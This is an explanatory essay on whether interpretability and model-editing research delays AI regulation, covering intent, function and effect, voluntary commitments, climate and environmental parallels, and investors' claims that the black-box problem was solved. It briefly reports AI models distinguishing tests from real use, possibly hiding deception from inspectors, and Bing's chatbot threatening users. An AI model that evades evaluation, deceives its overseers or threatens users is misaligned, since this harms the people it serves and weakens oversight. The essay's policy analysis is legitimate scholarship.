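# Does research on reading and editing AI models delay regulation? The evidence, and how to weigh industry motives

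## What is the claim, and which tools is it about?

AI companies fund research intended to show what happens inside their models and to change what those models know or do. The delay claim, made by some critics, is that the promise of this research serves to postpone binding regulation. They say companies keep operating under rules they wrote for themselves while lawmakers wait for a technical fix or accept that the science is too young to legislate on.

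The claim that this research delays regulation can be any of three accusations. The first, about intent, is that companies fund the research in order to delay rules. The second, about function, is that somebody uses the research to delay rules, whatever its purpose was. The third, about effect, is that rules came later, or were weaker, because of the research.

A company can fund research in order to delay regulation without actually delaying it. Suppose Halden, a fictional company that sells a language model, runs a laboratory that is building a lie detector for such models. Its home state's legislature is considering a bill that would force companies to let outsiders test their models before release. Halden's chief executive funds the laboratory because she expects lawmakers to wait for its results. The results disappoint, nobody at the capitol hears of them, and the bill passes on schedule.

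Suppose instead that she is sincerely afraid of models that lie, and supports the bill. A trade association she has never joined finds the laboratory's paper, and its lobbyist tells the committee that the problem is nearly solved and the bill can wait. The committee ignores the lobbyist. The research was used to argue for delay, although it wasn't meant for that and didn't affect the law. Or suppose there is no scheming executive and no lobbyist. The committee's chair reads about the lie detector in a newspaper, decides on her own that the problem is being handled, and postpones the bill to the next session. The research delays the law by a year, though nobody funded or used it for that purpose.

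Evidence for one reading therefore need not support the others. Budgets and internal memos can help show intent, while testimony and lobbying letters can help show function. Effect is harder to show because it requires an estimate of what a legislature would have done without the research. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes a related academic argument, mostly about function, and does not argue that the technologies it discusses fail to protect anyone. Its cases include encryption, synthetic data, model evaluations and alignment techniques, but not interpretability or model editing, so anyone who extends the argument to these tools needs new evidence.

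### Why engineers call a model a black box

In ordinary software, behaviour comes from instructions that somebody wrote. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. A language model instead learns patterns that nobody programmed. Engineers set up a network of simple units in layers, joined by connections of adjustable strength, and run enormous quantities of text through it. When the network predicts the text badly, the training procedure adjusts those strengths, called weights or parameters, so that the prediction improves a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions.

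The company then owns a file of billions of numbers. It can read every number but mostly cannot tell what a given one contributes to a given answer, and in that sense the model is a black box. Outsiders face a further obstacle because many leading companies keep the numbers private. The writer Haley Moller notes in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)* that the most ambitious work on a model's internals depends on access that, in most cases that matter, only its maker has.

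### Tools for reading a model and tools for changing one

Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, a researcher might trace back through the network to find which entries in the application lowered the score most.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the internal features and computations that produce an output. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Activity representing Dallas triggers activity representing Texas, which combines with "capital" to trigger Austin. The loan researcher learned which inputs mattered, while someone who has traced the Dallas chain also knows the steps in between and could try interfering with one of them.

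Finding such steps is difficult because most single units in a network respond to unrelated things. Models represent more concepts than they have units, and the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. To separate the concepts, researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activity at one point in the model, a long list of numbers, and rewrites it as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Training pushes it to keep few entries active while still rebuilding the original list accurately from the longer one. Each entry in the longer list is called a feature. To label a feature, a researcher or another AI model collects the passages of text that activate it and looks for what they have in common. The label is an interpretation of those examples and can be wrong. Anthropic's team labelled one feature "genres of music that express discontent"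 in this way.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour while it runs by adding to or suppressing part of its internal activity. In a public demonstration, Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in conversations about other things. The old behaviour returns when the steering stops, because the model's stored weights have not changed.

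Model editing changes a particular fact or behaviour by adjusting the model's stored parameters, without retraining the whole model. For example, a model may still name a charity's former director because she retired after the company gathered its training text. An editor looks for the parameters involved and adjusts them so that the model gives her successor's name. The edit should leave everything else unchanged.

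Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge, such as a patient's leaked medical file or a method for making a virus more infectious. Teaching the model to refuse requests for this information is not enough, because the model may still contain it and a differently worded request may bring it out.

### Which rules would need the tools

The claim is about binding rules, which a court or an agency can enforce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of what companies do to manage AI risk is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of it by law. Whether immature tools are a reason to delay a rule depends on the kind of rule.

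| Kind of rule | What the company must do | Does it need a working interpretability or editing tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or report its safety practices, test results and incidents | No |
| Mandatory testing or audit | Submit its models or procedures to inspection | No, unless the law requires inspection of the model's internals |
| Liability | Pay for harm that its model causes | No, though a tool might help to prove the cause |
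| Licensing | Get permission before training or release | Only if the conditions include evidence from inside the model |
| Right to explanation | Tell a person why a model decided against them | Often, if a large network made the decision |
| Right to correction | Put right a false statement about a person | Partly: a filter can block the statement, but the model still stores it |
| Right to deletion | Remove a person's data | Largely, unless the company retrains the model without the data |

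A duty to disclose is the clearest example of a rule that doesn't depend on mature interpretability science, and Amodei, who has a stake in the outcome, supports one. It would cover a company's safety practices, including how it uses interpretability to test models before release. In the same passage he opposes, for now, a law that would make companies run what he calls an "AI MRI" on their models, arguing that the practice is so undeveloped that it isn't clear what such a law should ask for. So the "not ready" argument, that binding rules are premature because the science they would rest on is immature, has force against a mandatory scan but none against a duty to disclose. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) lists other process regulations that need little of this science: developers would register their models, document risky behaviour, report what they do about it and monitor the models' effects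 on society.

Inspectors can do a lot of testing from outside a model, by setting it tasks and trying to make it misbehave. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. But performance on outside tests does not reliably predict risk after release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Where deception is the worry, Amodei compares questioning the model to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. A testing law can therefore start without interpretability tools, but a pass means less than it would if inspectors could also look inside the model.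 That is a good argument for revising the law as the tools improve, but not for having no tests.

Licensing has worked for products that nobody fully understands. Drug regulators approve medicines based on trial results, even though the mechanism of some, such as lithium, is still unsettled. Liability can work the same way, since a company's records and the model's observable behaviour supply much of the evidence about what happened and whether the company took care. A victim may still struggle to show that the model caused the harm. In that case, the lack of a tool to establish the cause protects the company, and a legislature that waited for one would prolong that advantage. It could instead shift the burden of proof to the company.

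The state of the science matters more for rules that protect individuals' rights. Amodei notes that opacity already keeps models out of mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable decisions. That rule binds lenders even without a tool for reading models, so for now they have to use something simpler. A tool would let them use a large model and still obey the rule. Lenders might also evade the rule, because the law may not define what counts as an explanation. Moller, drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, warns that an account composed after the fact can be a plausible story about a process that nobody has seen.

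Correction and deletion are even harder. In a database, a clerk can find the right row and change or remove it, but a model has no such row. The company can retrain the model without the data, which is expensive, filter the output and leave the data in place, or try editing or unlearning. A company that says it cannot comply may be telling the truth, and lawmakers then have to decide whether to relax the right or restrict the product.

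*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says the tools could help with legal duties on evaluation under the European Union's AI Act, explanation under its data protection law, and copyright. A tool can help with a duty without being a precondition for imposing it, and much of the dispute over delay depends on whether people make that distinction.

### Who makes the claim, and who rejects it

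Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, came close to alleging intent in *EIS XIII* (2024), where he wondered whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability agenda better than practical safety work did. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries more broadly that talk of safety lends harmful systems a "veneer of safety" and has already pushed some regulation in poor directions. Moller says that company interpretability research produces legitimacy but does not allege that it delayed a law. Some of the critics are connected. Yew and Judge thank Casper for his help, and he co-wrote the paper by Sharkey and colleagues, which acknowledges that people have misused the field's progress to lobby against rules. The site AI Frontiers also lists *Smokescreen* under his name, though its Substack copy carries Hiscott's. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind,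 rejected part of Casper's case. He replied that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, not Anthropic's researchers, was to blame for telling governments that the black box problem was solved. Casper accepted much of this but maintained that the way researchers headline their results contributes to the misconception. Potts answers six objections to interpretability without mentioning delay, which may mean that the charge is more common among critics of policy than among sceptical engineers. David Bau, an academic in the field, asked the US government for a standards group as well as research money in *AI Action Plan RFI*, which is evidence against the view that the whole field wants research in place of rules. Other critics suspect the companies of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the industry or its largest firms. *Smokescreen* argues that industry leaders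 play up the danger so that regulators will rely on them for guidance. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes both complaints. It says that government let industry expertise lead its work on AI safety, and that much of the industry still fought California's proposed documentation and review requirements for the largest developers.

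## How could a promised tool delay a law?

For research on AI models to delay a law, something that happens in a laboratory has to affect a decision in a legislature. Five premises set out how:

1. Somebody promises a tool that will explain or correct what models do.
2. Lawmakers hear the promise and believe it.
3. They postpone or soften a rule because of it.
4. The companies gain from this.
5. The companies meant it to happen.

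The charge about effect depends on the first three premises, and the fourth gives companies a reason to welcome the delay. The fifth is necessary only for the charge about intent. The charge about function requires only that somebody offered lawmakers the promise as a reason to wait.

Any of the five can be false. The first is false if the researchers reported a modest result and nobody inflated it. The second is false if lawmakers never heard of the tool or were not swayed by it. A legislator who has already decided to oppose a bill may quote the research because it sounds respectable, in which case it helped him justify his position but didn't change his mind. The third is the hardest to establish, because bills fail for many reasons. If the governor of Halden's state would have vetoed the testing bill anyway to keep AI companies from leaving, then the lie detector did not delay the law.

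The fourth premise may be false, though it seems likely to be true. A company might prefer one national rule now to a dozen different state rules later, or might sell to hospitals that distrust an unregulated supplier. The fifth is false if the company wanted the research for another purpose, such as finding faults in its product. It is also false if the company foresaw the delay and welcomed it, but would have paid for the research anyway.

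A critic who finds every premise plausible can still be wrong to accept the conclusion. If each of the first three premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 51 per cent.

### Three arguments for waiting

A lobbyist can use a promised tool to argue for delay in three ways. The "already solved" argument is that rules are unnecessary because engineers have dealt with the problem. Andreessen Horowitz made this argument in its statement to governments about the black box. It is powerful against rules meant only to address opacity, but easy to refute, because any researcher in the field can testify that the problem remains.

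People who make the "not ready" argument concede that the problem is unsolved and ask lawmakers to wait. Amodei made a version of this argument about model evaluations in his 2024 letter on California's SB 1047. The argument is harder to refute because it is often true.

These two arguments conflict, because a tool that is too crude for a law to require is also too crude to make the law unnecessary. An industry can still benefit from both, because an investor can make one while a laboratory makes the other. Each may be sincere, so the inconsistency is weak evidence of bad faith. Much stronger evidence would be one company telling its customers that the tool worked and telling a committee that it didn't. Even then, the company might have an answer, because the standard of proof depends on the use. For example, a police officer can use a handheld breath tester to decide whom to arrest, but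 a court requires a better machine before it convicts.

If success in the laboratory supports the "already solved" argument and failure supports the "not ready" argument, then no result could count against the claim that the research delays regulation. Critics therefore can't infer delay from the state of the science. They have to show that somebody made one of these arguments about a particular rule, and that the argument helped delay it.

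Finally, a company can offer a voluntary measure in place of the rule. Suppose Halden promises to run its lie detector on every model before release and publish a summary, and the committee then drops the requirement for outside testing. Halden only had to look like it was dealing with the problem, without saying whether the science was mature. The promise may give the public some protection, but Halden decides what counts as a pass and can stop testing whenever it likes.

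Such voluntary measures are common. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a Seoul summit in 2024, as well as voluntary codes from the G7 and Canada.

The suspicion that promised technical tools serve to delay laws is older than the current wave of AI safety research. In 2019 the scholar Rodrigo Ochigame argued that the field of "ethical AI" was an attempt to steer regulators away from strict rules and towards letting companies regulate themselves. Yew and Judge, who build on this account, write that when a series of scandals in 2018 prompted talk of regulation, companies shifted the discussion to ethical principles, responsible practices and technical adjustments for bias. Ochigame ranked the kinds of regulation that technology companies would prefer. Their first choice would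 leave responsible practices voluntary. Their second would encourage or require technical adjustments that don't cut much into profits, such as asking the police to use "fair" facial recognition when the alternative might be to ban them from using it at all.

Interpretability would fit into that second kind. A law could require a company to explain its model's decisions without limiting where the company sells the model. Such a rule would be softened but not delayed, so a critic who looks only for postponed bills would miss it.

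### Avoiding a law and changing one

Yew and Judge take their framework from the law professor Tim Wu, who in 2003 described computer code as a way to reduce a law's burden on the people it binds. Wu distinguished two mechanisms, avoidance and change. Avoidance leaves the law as it is but makes breaches harder to detect, or achieves the same result through conduct the law doesn't cover. His main example was peer-to-peer networks such as Napster and KaZaA, whose design made copyright difficult to enforce. Change means getting the law altered, which Wu associated mainly with lobbying. Yew and Judge add that a technology can also help change the law, because a company can point to it when asking for a lighter rule. They apply this framework to six technologies.

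| Technology | Mechanism | How a company can use it against a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Avoidance | Argue that encrypted data is no longer personal data |
| Decentralised training | Avoidance | Leave data on users' devices and argue that the company never collected it |
| Synthetic data | Avoidance | Argue that generated data needs no consent or attribution |
| Open-source models | Change | Ask for an exemption in the name of innovation |
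| Evaluations | Change | Offer voluntary commitments based on tests |
| Alignment techniques | Change | Present models as supervising one another, which blurs who is liable |

A promised tool can delay a law even if the technology works. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match encrypted records of shop purchases with people's online activity, so that Google could learn whether somebody who saw an advertisement later bought the product. The encryption hid each company's raw records from the other, but it also let Google learn more about its users while arguing that no personally identifiable information had been shared.

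Attempts to change a law don't always work. In its 2021 comments on the European Union's draft AI Act, Google asked legislators to exempt open-source software, and the final Act does so, with exceptions that include high-risk systems. Google also wanted priority for privacy-enhancing techniques, because it said they would prevent some systems from demonstrating compliance with the draft's dataset requirements. The Act contains no explicit exemption for those techniques. Others also asked for the open-source exemption, so legislators might have granted it without Google's request.

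The framework extends fairly easily to the tools that Yew and Judge leave out. A company would be using unlearning as an avoidance mechanism if it told a court that it had unlearned a person's data and so had nothing left to delete. It would be using unlearning as a mechanism of change if it told a legislature that the technique made a right to deletion unnecessary. These examples are hypothetical and don't establish whether anybody has done either.

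The part of the argument most relevant to interpretability is about evaluations. Several companies have adopted if-then commitments, which are promises to add certain protections if a test shows that a model has reached some dangerous level of capability. Yew and Judge describe a loop in how companies talk about these tests. Companies say the tests are rigorous, so voluntary commitments based on them should satisfy the public. They also say the science is still young, so governments should fund more research and hold off on detailed rules. The new research then makes the tests look more rigorous, which makes the voluntary commitments more credible.

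The supporting quotations are real, but they come from different years. OpenAI called risk evaluation nascent in 2023 and wrote of science-backed evaluations with "high precision and high recall" in 2025. Amodei's letter is from 2024, and the Anthropic policy that includes the phrase "strong evidence" is the 2025 version. A young science can improve in a year or two. But Anthropic had already published a policy of this kind in 2023, so it was relying on the tests before it called them immature. To show the same loop for interpretability, a critic would need to find a company that bases its release decisions on what it sees inside a model while telling lawmakers that nobody can yet see inside reliably enough for a rule.

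Governments joined this effort when they set up AI safety institutes. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) report that the earliest institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, focus on safety evaluations and have no regulatory powers. They also report worries that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. Yew and Judge fear that such a body ends up reassuring the public about a private system of safety. They cite reporting that the UK institute often does not disclose its results or whether companies acted on them. But a government can combine research with regulation, as the EU does through its AI Office, which evaluates models and regulates the market.

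### Waiting for more evidence

A broader version of the "not ready" argument is that lawmakers should act only on evidence of harm, and that there isn't enough for many of the risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the companies hold much of the evidence and have no duty to release it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. If the evidence would come only from disclosure, lawmakers who wait for it before requiring disclosure may wait a long time.

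Casper and his co-authors say industries have exploited this before, in what they call a "deny and delay" playbook. They present three similar pleas for more evidence, from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The resemblance isn't strong evidence about AI, because people who are right to ask for more evidence use the same words as people who are stalling. The paper also warns against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one group.

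Its better argument depends on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient would be substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label would be process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that a poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone substantive regulation. They think it is a reason to speed up process regulation, which produces the missing information. They list 15 process goals, including protection for whistleblowers and risk assessments by independent outsiders. By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine and the UK only one, by having a safety institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent assessments.

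Opponents reply that premature rules also do harm. A legislature that doesn't understand a technology may regulate the wrong thing, and companies then spend money on compliance that protects nobody. For example, some proposals apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which is easy to measure but can be a poor guide to how much harm a model might do. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argues that lawmakers should keep the existing rules until they know what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

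Casper and colleagues answer that if a threshold only triggers registration, drawing it badly creates no more than some unnecessary paperwork. That is persuasive for registration, but they don't estimate what all 15 duties would cost a smaller developer. They also respond to the fear that disclosure will lead to heavier rules later. They say it might, but only if the information persuades policymakers, and they argue that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information.

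The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, whose article Casper and colleagues criticise most, demand a high standard of evidence only for what they call highly committal policy. They also call for registration and incident reporting, though they don't say what regulators should do about them. The distinction between process and substance also needs to be amended, because the compulsory "AI MRI" that Amodei opposes would count as process regulation. Even so, there is a good reason to postpone it, since the tools are immature.

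### Do voluntary measures weaken the demand for laws?

The third premise, that lawmakers relent because of what companies offer, has been tested almost directly in environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental regulation. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by firms dissuaded all three from seeking stricter government rules.

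The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017), reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined. If people react in the same way to AI companies, one company's interpretability laboratory shouldn't reassure them much, while a pledge by the whole industry to inspect its models might. The result for officials is the most relevant to the delay claim, although an official's answer in an experiment is easier to change than a vote on a bill, which other lobbyists and constituents also try to influence.

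In a 2019 article for Stanford Graduate School of Business, Malhotra explained that a firm that goes beyond what the law requires may be signalling to citizens, activists and politicians that it is solving the problem and that they needn't pursue a burdensome rule. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models how regulators, firms and activists who organise boycotts interact. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also delays regulation. The delay may be worth accepting if the voluntary measure solves the problem and costs less than a law would.

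A voluntary measure sometimes achieves at least part of what a law would. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, more than 1,200 firms pledged to cut emissions of 17 toxic pollutants further than the law required. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that regulators scrutinised participants less, that firms joined because they expected this, and that pollution fell. The companies gained, as they had intended, and so did the public. So even proving the fourth and fifth premises wouldn't show that the public had lost out, because one would also have to know whether the voluntary measure worked.

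The closest experiment on AI tested a different question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge packages of rules with varying features, to estimate how much each feature matters. Across seven countries, people on average preferred government authority to private authority, and safety to innovation. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and respondents in India and South Africa showed no significant preference either way. A poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that US voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22. The institute is an advocacy group, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

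These results show that many people, given the choice, would rather have a rule than a promise, but not how people who want a rule react when they learn that companies have made a promise. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey, suggests that high trust in AI may reduce support for government intervention. If news of an interpretability breakthrough raises trust in AI, it could lower the demand for rules. But the survey found only a correlation, and people who dislike government intervention may be more inclined to trust the technology. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. A direct test would be to show a news story about a breakthrough to a random half of a group of legislative staff, then ask all of them about the same bill.

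### Promised technologies in climate policy

In the environmental experiments, companies offered something they were already doing. Interpretability is more often a promise about the future, so climate policy is a better comparison. McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, trace such promises through five phases of international negotiation, from the Rio summit of 1992 to the Paris agreement of 2015. Governments first aimed to stabilise greenhouse gases, then to cut emissions by a percentage, then to hold carbon dioxide below a certain concentration, then to stay within a total emissions budget, and finally to limit the rise in temperature. New technological promises accompanied the changing targets. Nuclear power was an early one, followed later by equipment to capture carbon at power stations, and then by plans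 to burn plants for energy and bury the resulting carbon.

The promises affected policy partly through the computer models that governments relied on to find the cheapest way to meet a target. If a model includes machines that will remove carbon decades from now, and counts future costs as smaller than present ones, its cheapest plan has fewer cuts today. When the machines don't arrive, the remaining task is larger, and the next set of models includes even more removal, which is now necessary to meet the target rather than just cheaper.

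Carbon capture and storage (CCS) also had a more direct effect. It was promoted as a way to cut emissions from fossil-fuel power stations by up to 90 per cent. It got little further than research facilities, but McLaren and Markusson say the promise that new fossil-fuel plants would be "CCS-ready", or prepared for capture equipment later, helped companies to keep building them.

Their study is a history, with national examples mainly from the UK, and it doesn't estimate how much faster governments would have cut emissions if nobody had promised these technologies. Politicians who dislike expensive cuts might have found another excuse. The parallel with AI is also incomplete. Legislators have no model that subtracts future interpretability from the regulation they need today, so a promised tool would have to work by persuasion. But the danger of waiting does apply to AI. AI companies project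 that it could take five to ten years to understand models' internals reliably, according to *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. A legislature that waited for the tool would leave several generations of models unregulated, and the tool might still not be ready when expected.

McLaren and Markusson write that people might make such promises in good faith and that the delay may become visible only in hindsight. The promises can therefore serve to justify delay, and perhaps cause it, without the scientists having intended it.

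### When does a benefit explain anything?

If nobody intended the delay, the fact that companies benefit from it isn't enough to explain why the research exists. The philosopher Jon Elster spent much of his career objecting to explanations that rely on benefits alone. Umbrella sellers benefit from rain, but their profits don't explain why it rains. A benefit comes after the thing it is supposed to explain, so the explanation must also identify a process that connects the two.

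The most obvious way a benefit can explain a practice is that somebody foresaw the benefit and acted to get it. Without intention, Elster required a feedback loop, in which the benefit keeps the practice going although the people involved don't realise it. Biologists can say that birds have wings because wings are useful for flying, since birds that flew better left more descendants. Social scientists who want to explain a practice by its usefulness have to find a similar process.

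One can imagine such a loop for interpretability. Suppose several companies open laboratories to study their models, purely out of curiosity. The laboratories reassure lawmakers, who don't regulate those companies, so the companies grow faster than their rivals. The rivals then copy everything about them, including the laboratories. Soon the whole industry has laboratories because they keep regulation away, even though no executive has noticed the connection.

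The claim that interpretability research exists because it delays regulation can be tested. If it is right, laboratories should spread and survive where they bring political relief, even when their technical results are poor. If companies instead expand them when results improve or customers ask for them, and close them when neither happens, then any delay is a by-product and doesn't explain why the research exists. McLaren and Markusson suggest a feedback loop for climate technologies, in which promises survive less because of their likely effect on the climate than because they are easy to model and suit current policy. Yew and Judge's account of evaluations may describe a similar loop. Neither study measures whether the loop keeps the research going. Until somebody does, critics need evidence of intent to claim that interpretability exists because it delays regulation, but not to claim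 only that companies use it for delay.

### How the same tools could bring a law forward

Lawmakers who believe in a tool might also pass a stronger rule. A limit on drivers' blood alcohol is much easier to enforce once the police can measure it at the roadside. Similarly, a reliable method for finding deception inside a model would let a regulator ban companies from releasing deceptive models and check whether they complied. The third premise would then be false, because the research would have led to a stronger law rather than a delay.

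Some interpretability researchers are asking for the conditions that would let outsiders inspect AI models. One obstacle is that a company can say inspection would expose its most valuable secret. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the model on a secure system and having researchers send their analysis code to it. They could study the calculations as the model runs but couldn't copy its parameters. If this works at scale, a legislature could give auditors access to a model's internals without forcing the company to hand over a copy. Casper and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Casper, Bau and others, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

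Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both the submission on interpretability and the paper on the pitfalls of waiting for evidence, so at least one researcher sees no conflict between funding the science and regulating now. But the submission doesn't propose a binding rule. It requests computing resources as well as the research money and the standards group, and its case rests mostly on American competitiveness. Tom McGrath, who also co-wrote the submission, co-founded Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability techniques and would probably benefit from such a programme.

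Even without a general law, government purchasing could give companies that want federal contracts a commercial reason to improve their tools. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that federal agencies buying AI for high-stakes work prefer systems that people can interpret, and count a poor understanding of a system's workings as part of its cost. The memo says this requires a ranking of how interpretable different systems are, which is currently difficult to define. Agencies that adopted the preference today would therefore have little basis for comparing systems, so in this case supporters of the rule are also making the "not ready" argument.

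In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose building inspection into the model from the start. Their "audit hooks" would keep a permanent record linking each decision to the internal pathways that produced it, which outside auditors, insurers and buyers could use as evidence. The authors, who work at the AI company Lexsi Labs, mention regulatory mandates but mostly emphasise private governance, such as certification and insurance, as a complement to public regulation. It might not remain a complement, because a certificate that every company in the industry holds resembles the voluntary programmes that made voters and officials less eager for a law in the environmental experiments.

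They also warn of "explanation theater", their term for a convincing account of a model's workings that fails under scrutiny. An auditor who accepted such an account would certify a model that nobody understood. If the law treated that certificate as proof of compliance, the company could meet its legal duty without making the model any safer.

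## Who has cited these tools to lawmakers, and were any laws postponed?

Nobody can rerun a legislative session without interpretability research, so anyone who blames that research for a late or weak law has to argue from individual cases, following what people said, when they said it and what lawmakers did next. Political scientists call this process tracing. The investigator works out what evidence a cause would have left on the way to its effect, then looks for it.

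Two of the method's standard tests, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named, suit the delay claim. One, the hoop test, checks for evidence that must exist if the claim is true. If Halden's lie detector delayed the testing bill, somebody with power over the bill must have heard of the lie detector before shelving it. If the committee shelved the bill in March and Halden announced its tool in May, the claim fails. If the dates fit, the claim remains possible but unproven, because by then the committee had also heard from the chamber of commerce.

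A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would nearly prove the claim, such as an email in which the committee's chair tells a colleague that she is holding the bill until the lie detector is ready. Failing to find such an email is only weak evidence against the claim, since people seldom write one.

Officials' published reasons are weaker evidence than the email. A governor who vetoes a bill picks reasons that will sound good, and his real reasons may be different. If he names a promised tool, that is close to proof that the promise delayed the bill. If he doesn't, the delay claim is less likely for that bill but still possible.

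### The investors who said the problem was solved

In November 2023 Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wrote to President Biden, who had signed an executive order a few days earlier that made developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government. The firm told him that advocates of safety guidelines often call AI models black boxes, but that recent advances had "resolved this issue". The firm didn't say which advances. The letter's signatories included Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The firm later made the same statement in written evidence to the UK Parliament.

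Senators heard the same claim at their forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December 2023. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) told them that advances by the industry "have now solved this problem". He was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI and against licensing, which he expected the largest companies to exploit.

Casado's case for open source depended on that sentence. He argued that a huge community reads the code and spots its flaws, which makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary". That is a good argument about a web browser, because a programmer can read every line of its code, but nobody can read a language model's parameters that way. The argument extends to language models only if somebody has worked out how they function internally, and Casado asserted that somebody had.

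Nobody had. The rebuttals appear in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both men campaign to stop the development of superhuman AI, so they have reason to stress how little anyone understands. But they quote researchers from AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it wasn't a reasonable misinterpretation. Leo Gao, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say that "we don't understand how neural networks work". Employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also co-wrote the paper by Sharkey and colleagues, which acknowledges that people had misused the field's progress in lobbying.

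According to If Anyone Builds It, Casado conceded when pressed that the statement wasn't true. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread what he signed and didn't care much about that issue. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has written to either government to correct the statement. Carmack signed because he liked open source, so his explanation is believable. It does less to excuse the firm, which submitted the statement to two governments and, through Casado, gave the Senate a version of it.

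Casper said that researchers' own headlines had contributed to the misconception, citing Anthropic's statement that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models. He asked researchers to write in ways that hostile readers would find harder to misuse, though he admitted the effort might not be worth it.

Anthropic made the statement in Casper's example in May 2024, six months after the letter to Biden, so it can't have misled the people who wrote the letter. They could have read Anthropic's October 2023 study, which analyzed a toy model with a single layer. In its announcement, the company wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models seemed to be engineering rather than science. That was optimistic, and a hurried investor might have taken it to mean the problem was "resolved", though only by ignoring the word "obstacle". Casper's general advice could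 still be right for later papers and lobbyists.

The documents show Andreessen Horowitz using the supposed success of interpretability as a reason against rules, which firmly establishes the charge about function. They are much weaker evidence for the charge about intent, because Andreessen Horowitz is an investor citing other people's results, and its letter doesn't show why Anthropic or Google DeepMind funded the work.

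There is no sign that the firm's letter had an effect in Washington. Biden had already issued his order when the firm wrote to him, and he kept it. In February 2024 Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, was still complaining to Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". The order lasted until Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The title of Trump's replacement order referred to removing barriers to American leadership, and Sherwood News' *America needs to be more like China to beat China at AI* describes the order as an attempt to remove the few restrictions the industry faced.

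Senators heard Casado's statement, and Congress never passed the licensing law that Casado opposed, so the claim passes a hoop test in the Senate case. But Congress has been slow to regulate technology companies on almost every subject, including many on which nobody has promised a technical fix, and would probably have done nothing about AI licensing even without the statement.

In 2026 the firm backed a more careful argument by signing an open letter in defence of models with published weights. The State of AI's list of signatories also includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, among others. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the letter argues that open models let a broad community examine their behaviour, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. That is true even if nobody has solved interpretability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the weights of their leading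 models private, did not sign.

### What the House of Lords did with the claim

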